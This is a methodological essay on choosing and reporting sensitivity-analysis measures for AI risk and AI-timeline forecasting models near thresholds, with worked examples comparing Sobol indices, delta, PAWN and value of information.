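Models that forecast when AI will reach a milestone usually come with simpler sensitivity analyses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which tests AI capabilities, plots the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research against one parameter at a time, while drawing the others from their distributions. The two parameters that delay automation the most are how quickly the returns to software research diminish and how slowly automation proceeds as AI improves. The others have modest effects.

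This is a global analysis, because all the other parameters vary while the chart follows one. It is also close to a first-order Sobol index, which would use the mean year instead of the median and reduce each curve to one number. Unlike the mean, the median exists even if some runs never reach 99%. But a parameter that makes both very early and very late automation more likely could leave the curve flat. METR's 99% is a chosen level on a continuous scale of automation, so the model's behaviour need not jump there.

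The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which METR's model simplifies, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how soon superintelligence will follow. Its Monte Carlo runs vary the parameters together, and some are correlated. To compare individual assumptions, the developers change one and hold the rest fixed. For example, with one developer's parameter values, full automation of coding arrives five years later, in 2034, if the length of coding tasks AI can complete grows at a steady exponential rate instead of an accelerating one. The developers call their sensitivity analysis basic. The arrival date is very sensitive to how much that growth accelerates, to its current doubling time, and to the task length that full automation requires. That required length is an uncertain threshold position, like $T$ in the small model.

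The AI Futures Model also has a dividing line. Suppose that, once AI does all the research, only its judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving. Each doubling of the research speed-up then takes $b$ times as long as the one before, so the doublings come faster and faster if $b$ is below 1. This happened in 38% of the December 2025 simulations, which is well inside the transition region.

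But crossing that line doesn't make the forecast jump. Ten doublings take 9.6 times as long as the first one if $b$ is 0.99 and 10.5 times as long if it is 1.01, compared with 3.2 times if it is 0.7 and 26 times if it is 1.2. The time needed to reach a fixed milestone therefore changes smoothly with $b$, and only the yes-or-no answer to whether progress accelerates changes abruptly. The full model is smoother still because it also includes growth in computing power.

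The developers also sorted their runs by outcome, much as Spear and Hornberger did. The value of $b$ is below 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those where a superhuman AI coder arrives in 2027. Part of this link comes from the developers' assumption that the parameters for coding progress and research judgement are correlated.

The Full Takeoff Model is an older forecast that accompanies a report by Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it estimates when AI could automate all cognitive work and how much earlier AI could automate 20% of that work. These milestones are also levels on a continuous scale. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 Monte Carlo draws in which the parameters vary together. It also ranks the parameters by importance using what Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity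 analysis", but the announcement does not explain how the inputs vary in that analysis.

Epoch AI reran the Monte Carlo analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power that full automation would need. This tests how much the results depend on the choice of distribution. None of the four measures can test that, because they all take the input distributions as given.

### Changing the probabilities in a Bayesian network

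In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose building the threshold into the risk model's output. They criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for treating a capability level as a strict line between safe and risky. They suggest using a Bayesian network instead, a diagram in which arrows show how the probabilities of some variables depend on others. An output variable could have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, and the network would calculate the probability of each.

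One suggested sensitivity analysis varies the probabilities of the root nodes, the variables with no arrows pointing to them, to see which changes affect the risk threshold most. This implies changing one node at a time, while a separate scenario analysis would set several at once.

This method can produce a different ranking from any of the four measures. Suppose the probability of intolerable risk is 10% if neither of two independent conditions holds. Condition A adds 50 percentage points and is 99% likely, while condition B adds 10 and is 50% likely. Raising the probability of A by one percentage point makes intolerable risk 0.5 percentage points more likely, compared with 0.1 for B, so A ranks first. B ranks first on delta, with 0.05 compared with 0.01 for A. The first-order Sobol index is 0.011 for both.

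Delta is low for A because A is almost certain already, but that doesn't reduce the effect of changing it. Jackson and colleagues want to know which AI capability would be most likely to breach a threshold if it advanced unexpectedly. Their method suits that question, which is about a change in the world.

### Validation without a track record

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most advanced models are expected to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Code doesn't define the term, and experts haven't agreed on what it should mean. A provider therefore can't tell from the Code which sensitivity measure to report. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

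AI risk models are hard to validate because the catastrophes they describe have not happened, whereas flood models can be checked against flood records. Workshop participants proposed internal checks as a partial substitute, including sensitivity analysis and tests of whether Shapley values stay stable. If the output hardly responds to large changes in a parameter, an error in that parameter may matter less. If the parameters keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least coherent.

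Both checks can mislead near a threshold. In the fire model, an analyst who tested only calm conditions would wrongly dismiss fuel age. A stable order is also weak evidence of a good model. In the small model with a jump of £10 million, the Sobol index and delta give stable but opposite orders at almost every crossing probability. PAWN's order changes, but that doesn't make the model incoherent.

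Correlated inputs make sensitivity checks harder to interpret. The number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Modelling every correlation would add more uncertain parameters, which they consider a strong reason to keep models small.

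They also report an emerging consensus that the field needs several models. One model might cover whether a threshold has been crossed, and another how safeguards reduce harm. If the same safeguards work best in models with different assumptions, that result is useful even when the models' estimates of yearly damage differ widely. Where the results differ on which safeguards work best, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most.

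Weather forecasters combine models using Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted. They can check their predictions within days, but AI risk modellers have no comparable record, so much of the weighting would rest on judgement. If one model implies that AI has passed a threshold and another implies that it hasn't, their average blends two regimes, and the weight on the first model acts as the probability that AI has passed the threshold.

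## Which measure fits the decision, and is one enough?

The Code of Practice lets providers choose their sensitivity measure, and many analysts use the one they know best. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) criticises the field for still organising itself around methods rather than purposes. It lists four purposes: exploring how a system works, finding inputs that can safely be fixed, deciding which data to collect, and supporting decisions. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025), a guide for non-specialists, similarly distinguishes between ranking inputs, fixing them and choosing where to collect data.

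If the analysis is meant to inform a decision and the analyst knows the options, the natural measure is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from learning an input before deciding. Often the analyst doesn't know the options because other people will use the results later, but some of the four measures can still be interpreted as values of information.

### Scoring the analyst's forecast

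Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic sensitivity measures as information value*, treat the forecast as the decision. The analyst reports something about harm, such as its mean or its whole distribution, and a scoring rule later grades the report against the harm that occurs. A scoring rule is proper if an analyst who reports what the model implies can expect the best score. An input's importance is the expected gain in score from learning the input's value before reporting.

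Suppose the penalty is the squared error. The best report is the mean, and the expected penalty is the variance of harm. Once the analyst knows $X_i$, the best report is the conditional mean, and the expected penalty falls to the average conditional variance. The gain is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_i)\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big),$$

which is the numerator of the first-order Sobol index. Learning every input would gain the whole of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so the index itself is the share of the possible gain that one input provides.

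Now suppose the analyst reports a probability density for harm, and the score is the logarithm of that density at the harm that occurs. The expected score of an honest report is minus the entropy of harm, so learning $X_i$ raises the expected score by exactly the mutual information between $X_i$ and harm. Probability placed near the actual harm does not improve the score, which is why mutual information does not depend on how far harm jumps.

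A third rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), does give credit for near misses. It amounts to asking "is harm at or below $y$?" for every $y$, giving each answer a Brier score and adding them up. In a 2018 draft of the article, Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, show that the value of learning $X_i$ under this rule is

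$$\mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left[\int \big(F_Y(y) - F_{Y\mid X_i}(y)\big)^2\,dy\right].$$

For the small model with a jump of £10 million, this measure is 2.42 for the crossing $C$ and 0.06 for the number of gangs $K$ at even odds. At $p = 0.01$, it is 0.10 for $C$ and 0.12 for $K$. The ranking changes at a $p$ of about 1.3%, compared with 0.08% for the Sobol index, because this measure doesn't square the distance harm moves. It also needs only a finite mean, so it works for the Pareto example, where Sobol indices are undefined.

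The draft recommends choosing what to report first, and then a measure whose scoring rule rewards that report. In one example, the forecast is the time until a critical event, which depends on two uncertain rates. The second rate scores 19% higher than the first on the variance-based measure but 11% lower on the CRPS measure. An analyst who publishes the whole distribution should use the CRPS result, because the variance-based measure uses squared error, which rewards only a correct mean.

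### Delta and PAWN as bets

No known scoring rule produces delta or the average Kuiper distance in every model, and the draft conjectures that none exists for either. It does prove a weaker result for cases where the analyst could learn only finitely many different things. In those cases, the average of any convex distance is the value of information under some utility function. A distance is convex if the distance to a blend of two distributions is never more than the same blend of the distances to each. Delta's distance and PAWN's largest gap are both convex, so the result covers delta and mean PAWN. It doesn't cover PAWN's median or maximum, because these are not averages.

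The utility function depends on the model, and the proof gives no usable formula for it, but a simple bet does. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that pay £1 if harm falls in a chosen set of outcomes, and prices each ticket at the probability of that set in the original output distribution. A bettor who knows only what the bookmaker knows can expect no profit. After learning an input's value, the bettor buys the one ticket with the largest expected profit. That profit is the total variation distance, and its average over the input's values is delta. If the bookmaker sells only tickets for "harm at or below $y$" and "harm above $y$", the average profit is mean PAWN.

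In the small model at even odds, a bettor who learns $K$ can make 75p by paying 25p for a ticket that is certain to win. A bettor who learns whether capability has crossed the threshold pays 50p for such a ticket and makes 50p. These profits, in pounds, are the deltas of 0.75 and 0.50. $K$ ranks first because every winning ticket pays £1, whether the harm is £1 million or £11 million.

Few decisions about AI safeguards have payoffs like that. *Invariant Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, in which Baucells and Borgonovo proposed the Kuiper measure, presents it as an advantage that the score stays the same whatever utility function the decision-maker applies to the output. This helps when readers can't agree on how much worse one level of harm is than another. But if a decision depends on that difference, a score that leaves it out can't be used to determine what the decision-maker should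 learn first.

### Whether to buy a safeguard

Suppose that in the small model with $p = 0.5$, a government can pay £$m$ million for a safeguard that removes the jump. The jump costs £5 million on average, so a government that minimises expected cost buys the safeguard if $m$ is below 5.

At $m = 3$ it buys the safeguard. If it could first learn whether capability has crossed the threshold, it would buy only after a crossing, and its expected cost would fall from £3 million to £1.5 million. That information is therefore worth £1.5 million. Learning $K$ is worth nothing, because the gangs do the same damage with or without the safeguard.

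At $m = 12$ the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. The government wouldn't buy it even if it knew that capability had crossed the threshold, so both pieces of information are worth nothing, although the crossing's Sobol index is still 0.997.

For any price and crossing probability, the value of learning $C$ is

$$V_C = \min(m,\,10p) - p\,\min(m,\,10).$$

These are the values at $m = 3$, beside two of the general measures:

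| Crossing probability | Value of learning $C$ (£ million) | Sobol index of $C$ | Delta of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.991 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 2.10 | 0.996 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.991 | 0.18 |

The information is worth most at $p = 0.3$, where buying the safeguard and not buying it cost the same on average. The Sobol index barely changes between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, and delta peaks at $p = 0.5$ whatever the safeguard costs.

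When the choice is evenly balanced, the value of learning $C$ is $10p(1-p)$, which is half the jump multiplied by the crossing's delta. This relation holds for a jump of any size as long as the regimes don't overlap. Doubling the jump doubles this value, leaves delta unchanged and quadruples the variance that $C$ explains. For a decision-maker who minimises expected cost, delta therefore underweights the size of the jump and the Sobol numerator overweights it.

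A different decision about the same model can reverse the ranking. Suppose a police operation costing £0.3 million would stop all the damage that depends on the number of gangs, $K$. That damage is $K/4$ million pounds and averages £0.375 million. Learning $K$ first is worth £87,500, because the police would not run the operation if there were few gangs, while learning $C$ is worth nothing for this decision. At $p = 0.01$ and $m = 3$, learning $C$ for the safeguard decision is worth £70,000, less than learning $K$ for the police operation, although the Sobol index is 0.92 for $C$ and 0.07 for $K$.

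Real evaluations of AI capability are imperfect, but the same calculation applies to them. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, so its result moves the crossing probability from 50% to either 80% or 20%. At $m = 3$, the test is worth £0.5 million, a third of the value of a perfect test. At $m = 1.5$, it is worth nothing, because even a 20% chance of a £10 million jump justifies spending £1.5 million. The test result still has a Sobol index of 0.36 for the crossing.

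Learning two inputs together can also be worth more than the sum of learning each alone. If capability and the threshold's position are equally uncertain, as in the earlier example, learning either one is worth £0.45 million at $m = 3$ and learning both is worth £1.5 million. An analyst who added up their separate values would undervalue a research programme that measured both.

These figures assume that the government is indifferent to risk. Analysts define the value of information either as the most a decision-maker would pay for it or as the gain in expected utility. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the two definitions can rank sources of information differently unless the utility function is linear or exponential. A cautious government's utility function may be neither, so the analyst should say which definition they used.

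### Two real decisions

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives two real cases in which inputs with sizeable Sobol indices have little or no value of information.

One case is a possible flood detention basin on the Danube in Bavaria. With a discount rate of 2% a year, its expected benefits exceed its costs by €6.8 million, so the model favours building it. Of the three uncertain inputs reported, the most important is the indirect damage from floods, with a first-order Sobol index of 0.34 and an information value of €215,000. The height of the dikes has an index of 0.05 and an information value of only about €200. With a discount rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million. The Sobol indices stay the same, but every input's information value falls to practically zero because learning more would be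 unlikely to change the decision. These are intermediate results from 200 model evaluations, so the exact figures may change.

The second case is the choice among three Swiss sites for a nuclear waste repository. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rock's uplift rate has a large Sobol index at all three sites, but it has no information value for this criterion because Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability of exposure whatever the rate is. None of the model's other inputs has any information value for this criterion either. More research on the inputs could make the probability estimates more precise, but it wouldn't change which site is best.

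Straub and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability that learning an input would change the decision. This is easier to explain than a sum of money, but it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. In the safeguard example at even odds, learning $C$ is worth £1.5 million at $m = 3$ and £50,000 at $m = 0.1$, although it changes the decision half the time in both cases.

They advise against calculating the value of information for inputs that nobody can learn. For example, the timing of next year's attacks may be random, while the reliability of a safeguard is unknown but knowable. The analyst can average over the random inputs first and then calculate information values only for the knowable ones. In an AI risk model it may be hard to tell which inputs are which, and treating random inputs as knowable makes the expected benefit of research look too large.

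### Choosing a measure for each purpose

When nobody has specified a decision, the analyst can still choose a measure to match what readers want to know:

| Purpose | Main measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Make a known decision | Value of information | Applies only to the options considered |
| Estimate expected loss | First-order Sobol index | Needs a finite variance |
| Estimate tail harm | Gain in a quantile score | Needs enough runs in the tail |
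| Estimate the crossing probability | Sobol index or mutual information of $C$ | Says nothing about harm after a crossing |
| Screen out inputs | Total Sobol index | Needs a finite variance |
| Describe the whole distribution | Mutual information or the CRPS measure | Only the CRPS measure counts distance |

A quantile score suits tail harm because it penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Suppose a government sets money aside for cyberattacks, and each pound of shortfall costs 95p while each unused pound costs 5p. The best fund size is then the 95th percentile of harm, which is £10.5 million in the small model at $p = 0.1$. Learning $C$ before setting the fund is worth £0.44 million, compared with £0.01 million for learning $K$.

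Pesenti (2022), in *Scoring based Sensitivities*, applies the same principle to other summaries of a distribution by choosing the summary first and then a scoring function that rewards a correct report of it. No scoring function works for the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which insurers call the expected shortfall, on its own, although some work for it and the 95th percentile together. The expected shortfall may still be worth using for a heavy-tailed risk, since the percentile stays the same however bad the outcomes beyond it become.

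The total Sobol index is the right measure for screening because it includes interactions. If the variance of harm is infinite, the analyst can calculate the index for the logarithm of harm instead, and a score of zero still means that the input has no effect. A small nonzero score is less reassuring, because the input might still change harm by many pounds when harm is extreme.

Delta and PAWN don't appear in the table because neither is the best guide to any of the purposes listed there. Delta is still a reasonable summary of statistical dependence for readers with different utility functions, and mean PAWN is a quick check on delta.

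### Should analysts avoid variance near a threshold?

A government that cares most about the jump would do badly to follow Chen and Li's advice against basing decisions on variance-based indices in the transition region. At $p = 0.5$ and $m = 3$, studying the crossing is worth £1.5 million for this decision, and studying the gangs is worth nothing. The Sobol index, which is variance-based, ranks the two correctly, while delta and mutual information rank the gangs first.

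The advice also works poorly in the fire model it came from. Suppose the average wind is 4.7 km/h and a planner must evacuate a town if the fire will spread faster than 80 m/h. At or below the wind threshold of 5 km/h, the formula gives at most 76 m/h, even in the hottest and driest air that Chen and Li allow, so learning that the wind is that low rules out the dangerous fire. Learning that the wind is 6 km/h makes that fire almost certain. The planner learns much less from humidity. With temperature and fuel age at their means, the chance of exceeding 80 m/h is about 4% at the highest humidity allowed and 22% at the lowest. Yet mutual information and PAWN both rank humidity first. Their rankings would be more useful to a planner who wanted to predict the exact speed of an ordinary slow fire.

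The Sobol index also has problems near a threshold. The crossing scored 0.997 in a case where learning about it had no value, and at small $p$ the index depends heavily on the modeller's guess about harm beyond the threshold. These problems are reasons to check the score against the available options and to vary that guess, but they don't justify switching to a measure that leaves out the size of the harm.

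### The case for reporting several measures

The best argument for reporting several measures is that readers have different questions. A finance ministry may want the expected loss, a regulator the probability of crossing the threshold, and an insurer the 95th percentile of loss. An analyst who publishes only one score per input has chosen which of these readers to serve, perhaps without realizing it.

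Borgonovo's 2018 draft shows how much the choice can matter. It applies eight measures to Level E, the nuclear waste model, whose output is the radiation dose to a person 300,000 years from now. The dose is extremely skewed, with a mean about 20,000 times its median. Counting an input as important if it scores at least a third as much as the top input, the draft finds:

| What the analyst reports | Important inputs |
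|---|---|
| Median dose | Water speed in the first rock layer |
| 95th percentile | Stream flow, then water speed |
| Mean dose | Water speed and stream flow, then three others |
| Density, logarithmic score | Water speed |
| Cumulative curve, CRPS | Water speed and stream flow |

An analyst who reported the mean but used mutual information would overlook four inputs. The draft concludes that a variety of measures is useful when nobody knows which report the readers will need, and that water speed and stream flow matter most overall. The list also shows that stream flow matters mostly for high doses, which a single ranking would not.

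Disagreement between the measures can also be a sign of a second regime. A high Sobol index with a low delta, like the crossing's at $p = 0.01$, usually means that an input rarely matters but has a very large effect when it does. A smooth model with a long tail can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that there is a threshold. Counting the runs on each side of a suspected threshold is a more direct check and takes less computation.

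### The case against

More measures give an analyst more chances to pick a convenient result. In the small model at even odds, someone who wanted funding for police could publish delta, someone who wanted funding for AI evaluations could publish the Sobol index, and both numbers would be correct. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues discuss a similar problem in research where many teams analyse the same question and get different answers. They recommend exploring all the possible modelling choices and measuring how much each contributes to the spread of results. This makes selective reporting harder, but only if the analyst publishes every combination. It also treats the choice of measure like any other modelling choice, even though two measures may differ because they answer different questions.

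Using several measures also produces more false alarms. Suppose that all four actually rank the same input first, but each estimate has a 10% chance of reversing the top two. If the errors are independent, about a third of analyses will show a disagreement caused only by estimation error. The fire study may contain an example, since humidity's low delta probably came from smoothing. Measures estimated from the same runs share some of their errors, which reduces false alarms but makes agreement less informative.

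An average of the ranks depends on which measures the analyst includes, and it doesn't correspond to any decision or forecast. In the small model at even odds, two measures rank $C$ first and two rank $K$ first, so the average is a tie. Leaving out PAWN puts $K$ ahead, and adding an index based on optimal transport puts $C$ ahead.

Perhaps the most serious danger is that readers will take agreement among the measures as evidence that the model is right. Suppose an analyst believes that AI capability is four standard deviations below the threshold, so $p$ is about 0.003%. Because all four measures use this threshold, they all rank $K$ first, with Sobol indices of 0.90 for $K$ and 0.04 for $C$, and the crossing appears hardly to matter. If the threshold is really at the analyst's central estimate of capability, $p$ is 0.5, and a government relying on these results would turn down a £3 million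 safeguard that prevents £5 million of expected harm.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, offer a partial check. Their method searches for the change in the input distributions that would alter the Sobol indices most, then recalculates the indices by reweighting the existing runs. It needs no new runs, which is useful when runs take a lot of computing. But if no existing run crosses the threshold, reweighting can't produce a crossing. The method also can't move a threshold that the modeller has fixed in the model. The analyst has to make its position an uncertain input and run the model with values on both sides.

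### One measure with a complement, or the curves themselves

Analysts can remove most of the scope for selective reporting by writing down the decision or forecast, and one primary measure that matches it, before seeing any scores. One complementary measure is usually enough, provided it differs from the primary measure in the way that matters near a threshold, which is whether it reflects how far harm moves. If the primary measure does, as the value of information and Sobol indices do, mutual information or delta can show which inputs matter for reasons other than the size of that movement. Reporting both mutual information and delta adds little, because neither reflects how far harm moves.

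The other option is to publish the curves behind the scores. Straub and colleagues plot the expected utility of each option against an input's value. The best decision changes where two curves cross. In one of their examples, three protection systems cost different amounts, and the uncertain input is a parameter that sets the typical load. The cheapest system is best when the parameter is below about 7, the middle one between 7 and 9, and the most expensive one above 9. Readers can see from the plot how precisely the analyst needs to know the parameter.

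For the safeguard at $m = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, plotting expected cost against $K$ gives two parallel lines, with buying always £2 million cheaper. A plot against $C$ shows that buying costs £3 million more if capability has not crossed the threshold and £7 million less if it has. The plots show why learning $K$ would not change the decision but learning $C$ could. No single index shows this. Someone who expects the safeguard to cost £12 million can move the buying line up by £9 million and read off the new answer.

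*Information Density in Decision Analysis* proposes supplementing the value of information with a related graph that shows which parts of an input's range contribute to the gain from learning it. The graph would help distinguish an input that is useful to know across most of its range from one that is useful to know only when it falls just above a threshold.

Analysts can't realistically study 96 curves, so for a large model they still need scores to choose which inputs to graph. A curve for one input also averages over all the others. If harm jumps only when capability is high and defences are weak, the curve for capability understates the danger to a poorly defended company. Plotting separate capability curves for strong and weak defences would fix this.

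The most useful combination is therefore a primary measure chosen in advance, one complementary measure, and curves for the few inputs that score highest on either measure.

### A short reporting format

All of this fits in a short table. Here is how an analyst might fill one in for the safeguard decision:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy a £3 million safeguard that removes a £10 million jump in harm |
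| Primary measure, chosen in advance | Value of information, assuming indifference to risk |
| Complement | Mutual information with harm |
| Crossing probability | 0.5, also tested at 0.1 and 0.01 |
| Primary scores at $p = 0.5$ | $C$: £1.5 million; $K$: zero |
| Primary scores at other probabilities | $C$: £0.7 million at 0.1 and £0.07 million at 0.01; $K$: zero |
| Complement scores at $p = 0.5$ | $C$: 0.69 nats; $K$: 1.39 nats |
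| Reason for any disagreement | $K$ distinguishes between levels of ordinary harm, which the safeguard doesn't affect |
| Estimation error | None, because the scores are exact |
| What would change the decision | A crossing probability below 0.3, or a price above £5 million |

In a real analysis, the entry for estimation error would give the number of runs, the number that crossed the threshold and how often the order of the top inputs changed when the analyst repeated the sampling. The entry for the crossing probability would list who estimated it and the evidence they used, since every score depends on it. If the analyst also publishes the runs for each option, readers who face a different price or have a different attitude to risk can calculate their own values of information without rerunning the model.
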